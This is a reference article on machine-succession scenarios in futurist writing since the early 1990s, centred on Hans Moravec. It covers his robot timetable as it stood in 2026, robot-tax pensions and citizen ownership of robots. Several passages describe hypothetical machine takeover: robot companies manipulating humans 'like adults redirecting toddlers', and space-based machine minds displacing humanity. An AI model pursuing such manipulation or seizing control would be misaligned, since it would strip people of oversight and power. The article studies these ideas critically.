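# Robot succession scenarios in futurist writing since the early 1990s

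## What machine succession means and where the idea was written about

Machine succession is the idea that machine minds will replace humanity as the dominant intelligent life, whether or not humans survive. From the early 1990s a small group of futurist writers worked out how this might happen, and the roboticist Hans Moravec supplied much of the detail. In June 1993, when he wrote the essay *The Age of Robots*, Moravec was a principal research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where he directed a mobile robot laboratory. He estimated that the best robots of the time, which cost as much as houses, had computers just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system. He predicted that half a century of improvement would lead to machines that reason as people do. Humanity, he wrote, will then have produced "a worthy successor" or, depending on one's point of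 view, outgrown its inherited limits and become something quite new.

Moravec had used nearly the same sentence two years earlier, in *The Universal Robot* (1991), and the phrase "worthy successor" now appears in arguments over whether AI should replace people. But the two halves of his sentence describe different events, because someone with a successor has gone or at least stepped aside, while someone who has changed, however much, is still there.

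### Five outcomes that share one vocabulary

Writers on machine succession tend to conflate at least five outcomes: humans losing their jobs, losing power, being replaced as the dominant form of life, going extinct, and gradually turning themselves into machines. Any of these could happen without some of the others.

Moravec expected cheap, capable robots to displace human labour so broadly that the average workday would have to fall almost to zero to keep everyone usefully employed. Even after this drastic change, people in his account still vote, own property and shop. Losing their jobs would not necessarily make them powerless, just as landlords who live on rents are not powerless.

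The loss of power is harder to spot. The robot companies in *The Age of Robots* obey human law and pay taxes that human voters set. To compete for human customers, they build increasingly accurate models of human psychology, until they steer people with small cues "like adults redirecting toddlers". Humans are then no longer in charge, even though no company has broken a law and no human has lost a right. *Displacement* is a convenient word for humans losing jobs, power or territory to machines. It is weaker than succession and can happen without anyone dying.

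The clearest example of replacement as the dominant form of life comes from a panel discussion that Moravec joined in March 1993, transcribed in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked what purpose computers would have once they were smarter than people. Moravec answered that they would be competing against each other. Another panellist, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, pointed out that Moravec had not said "competing against us". "No, we are out of the game," Moravec replied, and he described humans living in retirement on the taxes of fully automated companies. The humans in this scenario are alive and comfortable, but it still counts as succession because they no longer matter much to what happens next.

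Some writers went further and considered human extinction. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility" after the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and added that it might not be the scariest one. Moravec was blunter in *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 interview with him in *Wired*. He did not think humanity would last long once machine minds in space began to want the Earth for their own purposes, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

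Another form is self-transformation, in which people replace their biological parts, including the brain, with artificial ones until nothing biological is left. Vinge's most extravagant hope, that humans would become their own successors, was of this kind. If everyone did this, the species would disappear without anyone dying in the usual sense. Whether the people would have survived is a question about personal identity.

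Platt's article shows how easily different outcomes can be confused, because it describes a single forecast in several ways. The headline text has robots displacing us as the dominant form of life. A few paragraphs later they "render us extinct in our present form", which could mean that humans change into something else rather than die out. Platt eventually puts it to Moravec that the machines will bring about our demise, and Moravec objects that they will be a continuation of us. The confusion also affects what counts as evidence. Moravec offered Platt European unemployment, which he put at around 15 percent, as an early sign that his future was arriving, but unemployment figures are evidence about the loss of jobs and give almost no indication of whether humans will go extinct.

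People can expect succession without wanting it. *Successionism* is the view that the replacement of humanity by artificial minds would be good or should be welcomed. Vinge, for example, thought superhuman intelligence would probably arrive within thirty years, but said he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away.

### Uploading, MIPS and two kinds of inheritance

*Uploading* means copying or moving a human mind into a computer. Moravec usually called it downloading. His standard illustration, which he repeated for his NASA audience in the 1993 version of *The Universal Robot*, is a surgical operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain and scans the top few millimetres. It uses the scan and a thorough knowledge of human neural architecture to write a program that models that layer of tissue. Surgeon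 and patient compare the program's signals with those of the living cells, and the surgeon tunes the program until the two nearly match. The program then takes over. The layer of brain still receives its inputs, but its output no longer has any effect. The surgeon removes the layer and moves down to the next. At the end the skull is empty, the body dies, and the patient, who never lost consciousness, is in a machine with a new body and an adjustable speed of thought.

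Moravec also described gentler versions of succession. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a *New Yorker* review of Moravec's first book, describes one in which a device is implanted in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves between the brain's hemispheres. Through it, a computer monitors the person's mental activity and builds a model of it, later adds messages of its own, and takes over functions as the old brain fails. Leithauser complained that Moravec assumed the mind to be a kind of machine that other machinery can duplicate, and wrote that if this is wrong, most of the projections are pipe dreams. That seems right about uploading but less clearly right about succession, because a machine could outcompete people in business or in space without being a copy of anyone, and perhaps without having any inner life.

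MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, was the measure of computing power in the forecasts of the period. Platt notes that the first IBM personal computers managed 0.3 MIPS, and a good one in 1995 reached about 200. To compare computers with nervous systems, Moravec looked at the circuits of the human retina that detect edges and motion, and at computer vision programs that do similar work. He estimated that a computer would need a billion computations per second to keep up with a retina. If one computation counts as one instruction, that is 1,000 MIPS. Extrapolating to the whole brain gave him ten trillion computations per second, or 10 million MIPS, equal to fifty thousand good personal computers in 1995. This figure measures only speed. Moravec treated software as a separate problem, and he expected robotics to make the fastest progress on it by adding animal-like abilities to machines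 a few at a time.

Moravec argued that humans have two forms of heredity. One is genetic and carried by DNA. The other is cultural and passes from mind to mind by example, language, books and, recently, machines. He thought the cultural part already held far more information, and it changes much faster. A picture caption in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, from his later book, sets a village and a stone axe beside Manhattan and a microprocessor. Biology had more than a million years to adapt people to the village, but culture produced Manhattan far too quickly for biology to keep up.

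Waring, a scientist at the University of Maine, and a co-author, Wood, now argue that a shift in human inheritance from DNA to culture may be driving a major evolutionary transition, comparable to the appearance of multicellular life. "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast," Wood said in a statement that Nautilus quoted. Their work supports Moravec's contrast between fast and slow inheritance. But in their theory living humans still carry the culture, while Moravec's scenario requires that something other than humans be able to carry it.

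### The claim of *Mind Children*

Moravec made the case for machine succession in *Mind Children* (1988), the book behind all his writing of the 1990s. He observed that humans rely more and more on information kept outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. This culture still depended completely on biological people, he wrote, but each year machines took over more of its upkeep and growth. He predicted that machines would sooner or later maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Our DNA would then "find itself out of a job", because culture could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next without needing DNA to build its carriers.

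He called this a "new genetic takeover". The word "new" makes sense in light of A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation, which Vinge also mentions, that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on crystal growth. In that account, the chemistry of life once depended on something simpler and then outgrew it, and machines would now be doing the same to us. The world afterwards would be "postbiological".

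Even if machines become able to carry on human culture without humans, it doesn't follow that they will, or that humans will lose anything by it. The argument also needs some reason to think that people and machines will compete for the same things, and that people will be unable or unwilling to stop the machines from winning. In 1988 Moravec wrote as if this would happen more or less automatically, with the human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change". Five years later, speaking to NASA, he drew a much milder conclusion from the same premise. Meek humans would inherit the Earth as a nature preserve, subsidized by industry in space, and the machines would take the rest of the universe. Since the premise is compatible with both outcomes, it doesn't determine which one happens.

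The texts of the 1990s try to fill this gap with economics, law and the conditions of life in space, and they describe two paths. On the *welfare path*, robot industry stays under human law and supports everyone on Earth. Moravec told Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that "we will retire the entire human race". On the *expansion path*, unregulated machine minds compete and spread through space. Both names are this reference's labels, not Moravec's.

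### Magazines, conferences and books

Harvard University Press published *Mind Children*, which was later translated into six languages. Moravec also published an academic version of the argument, *Human Culture* (1989), in a volume on artificial life. In the same years he wrote for much less respectable outlets, and he had a sense of humour about it. His online CV, *Hans P. Moravec*, lists three pieces from 1988 under the joint title "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction".

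*The Universal Robot* appeared in the catalogue of an Austrian arts festival in 1991, in the science fiction magazine *Analog* in January 1992, in Siemens's company magazine a year later, and then in the NASA proceedings. Much of the forecast's presence in such different places comes from this one essay, though a reader who keeps finding it might take it for a consensus.

The most committed readers were those of *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More founded and edited, with 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. It was transhumanist, meaning that its writers wanted to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. The second issue included a review of *Mind Children*, according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*. Moravec contributed two articles, including *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), in which he called biological humans ill-equipped to colonise the universe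 and wrote of the machines that "space will be theirs". Other contributors included Ralph Merkle, J. Storrs Hall, Nick Szabo and the economist Robin Hanson, whose "If Uploads Come First" appeared in issue 13. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

Max More also edited the proceedings of Extro 1, the first Extropian conference, held on April 30 and May 1, 1994, at the Sheraton in Sunnyvale, California. *The Age of Robots* (1994) takes up seventeen pages of them. *PARTY* (1994), an invitation posted to the cypherpunks mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, asked "fellow travellers" to a potluck in nearby Cupertino the night before the conference.

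NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held the VISION-21 symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. It was meant to stimulate thinking about the sciences and technologies that space development would need over "the next thousand years", in the words of NASA's *Vision 21* (1993). The four keynote speakers were Moravec, Vinge, Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality, and Carol Stoker, who worked on telerobotics and Mars at NASA's Ames Research Center. Vinge's talk is the best-known early statement of the idea of a technological "Singularity", a runaway growth of intelligence beyond human control. On the closing panel, Stoker asked whether, if people were going to build machines that would put them out of business within fifty years, that was where they wanted to be. Krueger answered that the work had its own momentum and that there was a competition to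 get to the place she did not want to go.

Trade books brought the subject to a wider readership in the late 1990s. The cyberneticist Kevin Warwick published *March of the Machines* in 1997, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. Oxford University Press published Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* in November 1998. In the preface, which he posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec traced the book's ideas back through *Mind Children* to an article he had sold to *Analog* in 1978.

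These people read and quoted each other. Vinge's paper cites Moravec on computer hardware and credits Platt with the remark that AI enthusiasts had been promising superhuman machines for thirty years. Platt's interview quotes Vinge as saying that Moravec is beyond the "wildest extremes" of other technological optimists, which Vinge quickly added was praise. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

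Platt's interview is still the best companion to Moravec's essays. Platt was an insider who wrote science fiction about uploading and had contributed to *Extropy*, but he pressed Moravec on points the essays pass over quickly, such as whether robot companies would cheat on their taxes. He also got answers that *The Age of Robots* lacks. Moravec conceded that the arrangement on Earth was unstable, described how it might end, and put the probability of his projection at 50 percent or more. Platt paraphrases freely, so the wording needs to be attributed with care. The phrase about extinction "in our present form" is Platt's, and the one about a "swift and painless" takeover is Moravec's.

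## The four-generation robot timetable and how it has held up

Moravec based his dates on an estimate of how fast a computer would have to run to do a brain's work, which he derived from calculations about the human eye. He then used the price history of computing to work out when such a machine would be cheap enough to put in a robot.

### From a retina to a brain

The retina suited Moravec because it is brain tissue with a well-understood job. He sets out the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). About a million nerve fibres run from the retina into the brain, each signalling edges or movement in a small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, which gives his figure of a billion instructions a second,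 or 1,000 MIPS.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain requires a guess about proportion. In 1993 Moravec multiplied by ten thousand and got ten trillion operations a second. By 1998 he was multiplying by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained that he had first scaled by the number of neurons and then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. That account seems incomplete, because the neuron counts in the 1998 essay, 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, differ by a factor of only a thousand, which would put the brain at one trillion operations a second.

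The estimate of the brain's computing power can therefore vary a hundredfold with the choice of multiplier, but this affects the dates less than one might expect. Moravec held that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and at that pace a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by less than seven years. An error about the pace would matter more, and the dates would be least reliable if speed turned out to be the wrong thing to measure.

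Moravec offered one independent check on his estimate, from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a rate equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the near-even match as support for the estimate. But he had no separate evidence for the one-thirtieth figure. His older estimate would have implied an efficiency of about a third, which nobody could have ruled out either.

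### Four generations, a decade each

Moravec used these speeds to make a timetable for the *universal robot*, his term for a mass-produced general-purpose robot that runs different programs for different physical tasks. The table compares the version in *The Age of Robots* (1993) with the figures in *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 article for *Scientific American*.

| Generation | Dates (1993) | Power and animal, 1993 | Power and animal, 1999 | New ability |
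|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS, reptile | 5,000 MIPS, lizard | General-purpose perception, handling and movement, under fixed programs |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS, mammal | 100,000 MIPS, mouse | Learning on the job |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS, primate | 5,000,000 MIPS, monkey | Simulating the world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS, human | 100,000,000 MIPS, human | Reasoning |

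A first-generation robot would have the brain power of a reptile and, in most jobs, "the personality of a washing machine". If a worktop was too small for it to finish a kitchen task, its owner would have to rearrange the kitchen or get new software. A second-generation robot would make some false starts, then usually find its own way to do the task. Small programs would, for example, reward it for finishing quickly and punish it for collisions. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, added that owners might train such a machine with "good!" and "bad!", as people train circus animals.

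Third-generation robots would make most of their mistakes in simulation. They would simulate their surroundings slightly ahead of real time, so they could foresee a collision and change course. They could rehearse a new job many times before trying it, or watch someone else do the job and program themselves to do it. Fourth-generation robots would also reason about what they simulated. If told that water was running in the bathtub, a robot would foresee the overflow and go to turn off the tap.

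Each ability was to appear first in large computers at the factory and move into the robots a decade later. Supercomputers of 100,000 MIPS would do the learning for the first generation, whose programs would contain only the fixed results. By 2010 robots would have enough computing power to do some of that learning themselves, while the factory machines, by then at 3 million MIPS, would simulate robots at work. In the 2020s the robots would run those simulations themselves.

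Moravec labels the last figure in the 1993 column, three million MIPS, "human-class", but it is less than a third of the ten million he gives for a human brain in the same essay. The figure is probably missing a zero, because the first three figures rise about thirtyfold at each step and the fourth rises only threefold. A year later, the same table had 30 million MIPS in that place, well above the brain estimate.

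Moravec's end date hardly moved in these years. In his 1995 interview with Platt, he predicted universal robots by 2010, conscious machines by 2030 and human-level intelligence by 2040. In 1999 he still expected human-level robots by 2040, although his estimate of the brain's computing power had grown tenfold since 1993. He could keep the date because he now believed that progress had sped up, with computing power for the same price doubling every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year in the 1990s.

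The start of the timetable slipped. In 1993 Moravec expected the first generation between 2000 and 2010, and by 1999 he expected it "perhaps by 2010". The article's 2008 update, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, kept that phrase with two years to go and raised the computing power required from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS. Moravec thought a guppy's mental power sufficient for a reliable utility robot, and his estimate of that power rose from 1,000 to 10,000 MIPS between the two versions.

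### Moravec's paradox and the place of reasoning

Reasoning comes last in the table because Moravec thought it the easiest ability for a computer and the least useful to a robot without its other abilities. By 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. A few years later, when researchers attached cameras and arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up some blocks. In 1993 Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

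Machines can often do easily what adults find hard, but have difficulty with what a one-year-old does without effort. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than one hundred thousand, so people are superb at seeing and moving and clumsy at abstract thought, without noticing either.

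He expected machines to reason before the 2030s. By 2025, factory supercomputers would take a goal, such as assembling a given robot, and work out the control program by a kind of theorem proving. Separate reasoning programs would keep improving, and those of "40 years from now", about 2033, "should be quite superhuman". The fourth generation would combine robotics and reasoning programs in one body. The arrival of strong reasoning programs before competent household robots therefore doesn't count against his timetable.

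The evidence for the general rule, Moravec's paradox, is weaker. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a fair example in its favour: computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but matched people at outlining the objects in a photograph only in the 2010s. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox empirically. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict which will turn out hard. A list of striking examples can't settle this, because people remember the tasks that fit and forget those that are easy or hard for both people and computers.

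Recent robots also fit the evolutionary explanation poorly. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, interviewed in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* (2026), says that robots can now do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a human, but are nowhere near human dexterity. Animals moved around for hundreds of millions of years before any had hands like ours, so if a skill's age determined how hard it is to reproduce in robots, locomotion should have been harder than dexterity.

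### The software objection

Critics could accept Moravec's retina-based estimate of the computing power required and still doubt his dates, because the robots would also need software. John McCarthy, his doctoral adviser, believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. A 1998 article in the academic magazine Lingua Franca suggested that the shortage of hardware might be temporary and called software the "more formidable obstacle".

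Moravec favored the step-by-step approach of robotics. He wrote that imitating nervous systems directly was too slow and that conventional AI had dealt with "about one millionth of the problem". In his account, robots were gaining abilities in roughly the order in which animals had acquired them, and engineers could look at real brains to check the answers at the "back of the book". In *Progress in Robotics*, a review for the newsletter of an applied mathematics society, Case (2000) called this an accelerated rerun of natural history. The four generations correspond to the enlargement of the brain stem, cerebellum, midbrain and cerebrum, each of which took about 100 million years.

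The analogy shows that a route from simple to complex minds exists and that every stage along it can be useful enough to survive, but it doesn't show how fast robots will follow that route. Moravec wrote that robots were repeating the journey ten million times faster, but he got that number by dividing 100 million years by the decade he had already allotted to each generation. The repeat also depends on customers, because profits from each generation were supposed to pay for the next, and the robots on sale in the 1990s were not doing well. Case mentions one that was withdrawn from service after a month, when it mistakenly went down a staircase in a marked "no robot zone".

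Moravec had a better reply in the 1998 essay. He observed that as computers got faster, learning replaced more of the hand programming. When computers ran at 10 MIPS, software for reading printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS it could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs soon learned everything that way. He expected large computers to process huge training sets and distil the results into programs that could be copied into any number of robots. That is a good description of how companies develop AI today, and it answers the objection directly, since on this view faster computers produce much of the software through learning.

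Moravec still underestimated how important neural networks would become. *The Age of Robots* mentions them as one of several techniques for adjusting a robot's behaviour, but he expected the main abilities to come from modules that people designed by hand. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks a few metres from Moravec's office in the 1980s, and that Moravec considered the work a dead end. The article summarises Dan Kagan-Kans's July 2026 profile of Moravec for *New York* magazine.

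### The record to late 2026

The hardware forecasts did well. *Mind Children* projected that $10 million would buy ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would match that by 2030. The first date was for a machine fast enough for human-level AI, though readers sometimes take it as a forecast of the AI itself. Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had such a machine by 2004, built from 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million. By then he expected a $1,000 machine to reach 100 trillion operations a second by about 2030.

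Computers have not yet met that target. A personal blog, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), reports that an Apple desktop costing more than $10,000 could do 11 trillion floating-point operations a second. Floating-point operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, so the comparison is rough. Reaching his target would take about ninety times more computing per dollar, which would happen around 2032 at the old pace of a thousandfold increase every twenty years.

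The acceleration Moravec saw in the 1990s does not show up in his later examples. His 1999 article cites a $1,600 Apple laptop with a little over 500 MIPS, and the 2008 update cites a $1,099 one with about 10,000. That is close to a thirtyfold gain per dollar in nine years. Yearly doubling would have given about five hundredfold, and the older rate about twentyfold. In his review of *Robot*, Case read a chart as a forecast of 100 trillion operations for $1,000 by about 2020, and that date was wrong.

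The robots came much later than the computers. Nobody was selling a first-generation universal robot in 2010. Seegrid, the company Moravec co-founded, had sold its first dozen machines by late 2007, and they towed loads around warehouses along routes a person had first walked them through. They ran at about 5,000 MIPS, the figure he had given in 1999 for a robot that could do "almost any simple chore". The computing power had arrived on time, but the robots still couldn't do that range of chores, as expected under the software objection.

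One of Moravec's smaller forecasts came true. In 1999 he imagined a vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty itself. The Roomba of 2008 still moved at random, but cleaners like the one he described are now ordinary household goods. They do not have arms for dusting, which he expected to be the next step.

Moravec expected the second generation to have found "jobs everywhere" by 2020. In a 2026 review of the abilities of autonomous robots, the research group Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots in use still follow scripts or a human operator. The newest robots do learn, but mostly before they start work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026), a roboticist explains that someone guides the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model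 on the recordings. In Moravec's terms this is a first-generation arrangement, because the learning is done elsewhere and copied into the robot.

The third generation is due by 2030, and the evidence on it is changing month by month. The Robot Report dates Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 to late July 2026, in *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid running it picked things up from a table in 68 percent of attempts and from the floor in 46 percent. It succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, and 32 percent of attempts to use a dustpan. Google DeepMind says handling objects with several fingers remains challenging.

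Even a 92 percent success rate means about one failure in every 12 attempts. Moravec's standard for a commercial robot, based on watching customers return machines, was six months without a debilitating mistake. Robots that can do care work in the home are further off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that no robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would appear before 2028. In January 2026 he saw "no general purpose solution" in sight, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026).

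Moravec said in 1999 that it would count against him if robots still could not master some skill once their computers matched a whole brain. Fine handwork is the nearest candidate so far. But the roboticist in the *Scientific American* interview had designed his test around such tasks, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, because he believed they needed a sense of touch. Robots did them within months using only cameras, and he admits that he "wildly underestimated" the method.

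The timetable places the fourth generation no earlier than 2030, but parts of it already exist. Case cites as a marvel of the 1990s a program that settled a conjecture about Boolean algebras that had been open for more than fifty years. In 2026 AI systems regularly prove long-open conjectures, so the "quite superhuman" reasoning programs that Moravec expected in 2033 have arrived early, at least in mathematics. He also wrote that reasoning programs would "sometimes link to robot bodies", and companies have begun to connect the two. The robot maker Figure uses OpenAI's models to help its machines work out what a task requires, according to Epoch AI, and Elon Musk has said the language model Grok will coordinate Tesla's Optimus robots.

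The AI company Anthropic found in 2026 that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to handle movement. *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), a post by an MIT researcher, adds that the models are slow between commands and may be less reliable than conventional robot software.

Moravec wrongly predicted that robots would learn how the physical world works and that this knowledge would then "ground" disembodied programs' use of words. The programs instead learned from enormous quantities of text and images, with hardly any help from robots. Epoch AI now expects robots to rely increasingly on ordinary language and vision models to determine what needs doing and where objects belong.

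### Published scorings

Volunteers have scored Ray Kurzweil's forecasts more systematically than anyone seems to have scored Moravec's. The first exercise covered the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, the organisers split these into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. Nine people took part. An organiser later wrote in *Call for volunteers assessing Kurzweil 2019* that the results were mixed, with Kurzweil's record decent but "much worse than his own self-evaluation".

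A second panel of 34 people judged 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the panel rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality. Such percentages depend heavily on which statements are on the list, though. The panel gave its highest accuracy rating to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue, while a forecast that comes true in 2024 counts as false for 2019. Kurzweil was also far bolder than Moravec about hardware. The desktop computer that roughly matched Moravec's expectations fell short of Kurzweil's figure for 2019 by a factor of nearly two thousand.

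The main source for Moravec is the 2026 profile. According to Infobae, he told Kagan-Kans that the forecast was more or less on track and that the rest would not take so long. Kagan-Kans called the method crude, with a dubious figure for the brain and a smooth curve that computing never really followed, but concluded that the prediction had still hit its target. That is fair if the target is a program that talks and reasons about as well as a person by 2028, but it is much too generous as a judgment of the robot forecasts. The 1993 timetable had mammal-class machines learning their way around people's homes by 2020. Brooks, who publishes a scorecard of his own dated predictions every January, does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and his latest comment is that "we are not at all there".

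## The welfare path, a human retirement paid for by robot companies

The robots' late arrival postpones the welfare path but doesn't refute it. Moravec's economic argument starts when machines can do nearly every job more cheaply than people can, whenever that happens. He was trying to work out how people would then pay for anything.

### From wages to pensions

Moravec began with the industrial revolution. Factories ruined people who had worked at home, and the displaced workers competed for too few jobs. Wages recovered as working hours gradually halved and employers needed more workers. In his interview with Blair, he credited the unions with shortening hours and said this remedy had "run out of steam". Shorter hours spread the available work among more people, which would help little if capable robots did almost all of it.

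He then imagined an economy in which almost all humans work to amuse other humans while robots produce food and goods. A comedian can buy bread today because people who earn wages in bakeries and factories buy tickets. Once robots do those jobs, those wages no longer reach the comedian, and robots don't buy tickets. Money piles up in the companies and prices collapse. In what Moravec called "the ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

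Moravec corrected this picture at once because it leaves out the owners. A company can replace its workers with something more efficient, but its shareholders keep their dividends unless they sell. They would keep buying services, and everyone else would make a living by serving them. He compared this to feudal times, with robots as the serfs and shares in place of land. He doubted that a majority with votes, free time and good communications would put up with hereditary capitalists who did no work, and he expected them to vote to change the system.

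Moravec thought the American social security system could fund this retirement. It moves money from workers to retirees, although the government had presented it as a fund in which workers' contributions accumulated. He expected general taxes to subsidise it once the baby boomers stopped working. Legislators could then enlarge the subsidy with taxes on robot companies and gradually lower the pension age. He told Blair that the age would keep falling, retiring workers whom automation had shut out of the job market, until retirement began at birth. He said redistribution was the only answer, "despite my free-market reflexes", because urging people to work harder was pointless when their best could not match the machines.

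Suppose a country's primary industries sell 100 coins' worth of food and other goods a year. Materials and upkeep aside, they pay 90 coins in wages and 10 to their owners. The workers and owners spend half of this money on goods and half on services, and the service providers spend all their income on goods.

| Illustration, coins per year | Wages | Owners | Pensions | Kept by companies | Earned by service providers | Goods sold next year |
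|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Robots, no tax | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| Robots, tax of 90 coins | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Without the tax, sales fall by nine tenths, although the factories can produce as much as ever. If the owners keep drawing a tenth of the receipts, sales fall to one coin the year after. Companies could clear their warehouses by cutting prices, but the goods would go to the owners and the people they pay, and a former factory worker would get nothing without finding a customer. The tax returns the missing 90 coins to people, and sales recover.

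But the collapse depends on the companies leaving the 90 coins unspent. If the owners took all 100 and spent them, sales would stay at 100 without a tax. The companies might also spend the money on one another's machines. Moravec ruled out frivolous consumption by robots, but building more robots isn't frivolous, and industry could keep growing that way with hardly any human customers. So falling demand is the weaker of his two arguments for the tax. The feudal argument applies even if demand doesn't fall, because it concerns who gets the money and on what terms.

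### Albus and the citizen trusts

Moravec took one alternative from James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. Albus wanted to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Some people would squander their shares and have to work for others, but most would live on the dividends. Albus published a book about the idea, *Peoples' Capitalism*, in 1976, though Moravec dates the suggestion to the early 1980s.

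Albus returned to the subject in a paper for *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), which the Office of Technology Assessment prepared for the US Congress. He thought it premature to worry about a shortage of work. A typical industrial robot cost $30,000 to $80,000 to buy and install, which he estimated created two to four person-years of work somewhere in the economy. Sales were growing by about 35 percent a year, and he argued that as long as this continued, making robots would create jobs about as fast as using them eliminated jobs. That balance depends on continued growth because a robot is built once but works for years. When sales level off, robot-making employs fewer people, and the workers whom robots displaced don't get their old jobs back.

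For the long term, Albus proposed a working week of 30, 20 or even 10 hours, along with wider ownership of the machines. He mentioned employee stock plans, semi-public mutual funds, and individuals running businesses with their own robots. He wrote that if everyone owned the equivalent of one or two robots, everyone would be financially independent, and he called the result an "everypersons' aristocracy".

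*Path to a Better World* (Albus, 2011) proposed a way for people without savings to buy shares. The Federal Reserve would issue credit to local banks, which would lend it to ordinary citizens to invest in approved funds. Profits would repay the loans and then become dividends. To keep this investment from driving up prices, a second programme would withhold part of people's pay, taking more from high earners, and convert it into five-year savings bonds. Because this second programme relies on payroll deductions, it would restrain prices less as payrolls shrank. Albus described the influence of his economic ideas as slight.

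Ownership has one advantage over Moravec's tax that he didn't discuss, which is that shareholders receive dividends wherever the company moves, while a government loses its revenue when the company leaves. But people can sell their shares, and children whose parents had sold theirs would still need the pension. Owning a company also gives little control to people who can't follow what it is doing. By his 1998 book, Moravec expected robot corporations to be "owned only nominally by people", in the words of The Futurist's *Robots* (1999).

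The labour economist Richard Freeman defends a less sweeping version of the same idea in *Who owns the robots rules the world*. He argues that workers can come to earn more from capital than from labour if they own part of the machines that replace them. They would have to start acquiring that stake while they still have wages to save or bargaining power, whereas Moravec's pension can begin after their jobs have gone.

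### Keeping the companies lawful

Under Moravec's scheme, only humans could vote. He called this one of the very few advantages they would retain, and expected them to use it mainly to protect their pensions. Taxes would become a company's biggest expense, and most of its income would come from human customers. As now, a company could own property and make contracts but would have no right to life. Competition could put it out of business, and the law could fine, restrict or dissolve it, using force bought from other companies if necessary.

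Punishment is a poor defence against an offender much cleverer than the court, so Moravec also wanted *built-in law*, legal and moral rules placed in a company's motivation so that it wants to obey them. He borrowed the design from his fourth-generation robots. Powerful reasoning and simulation modules would devise plans, and much simpler conditioning modules would mark the likely outcomes as good or bad. The law would go into the conditioning modules. Moravec imagined an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, which make the robots in Asimov's stories protect and obey people. His version might contain all of corporate law, with human rights, antitrust provisions and weights for resolving conflicts between them.

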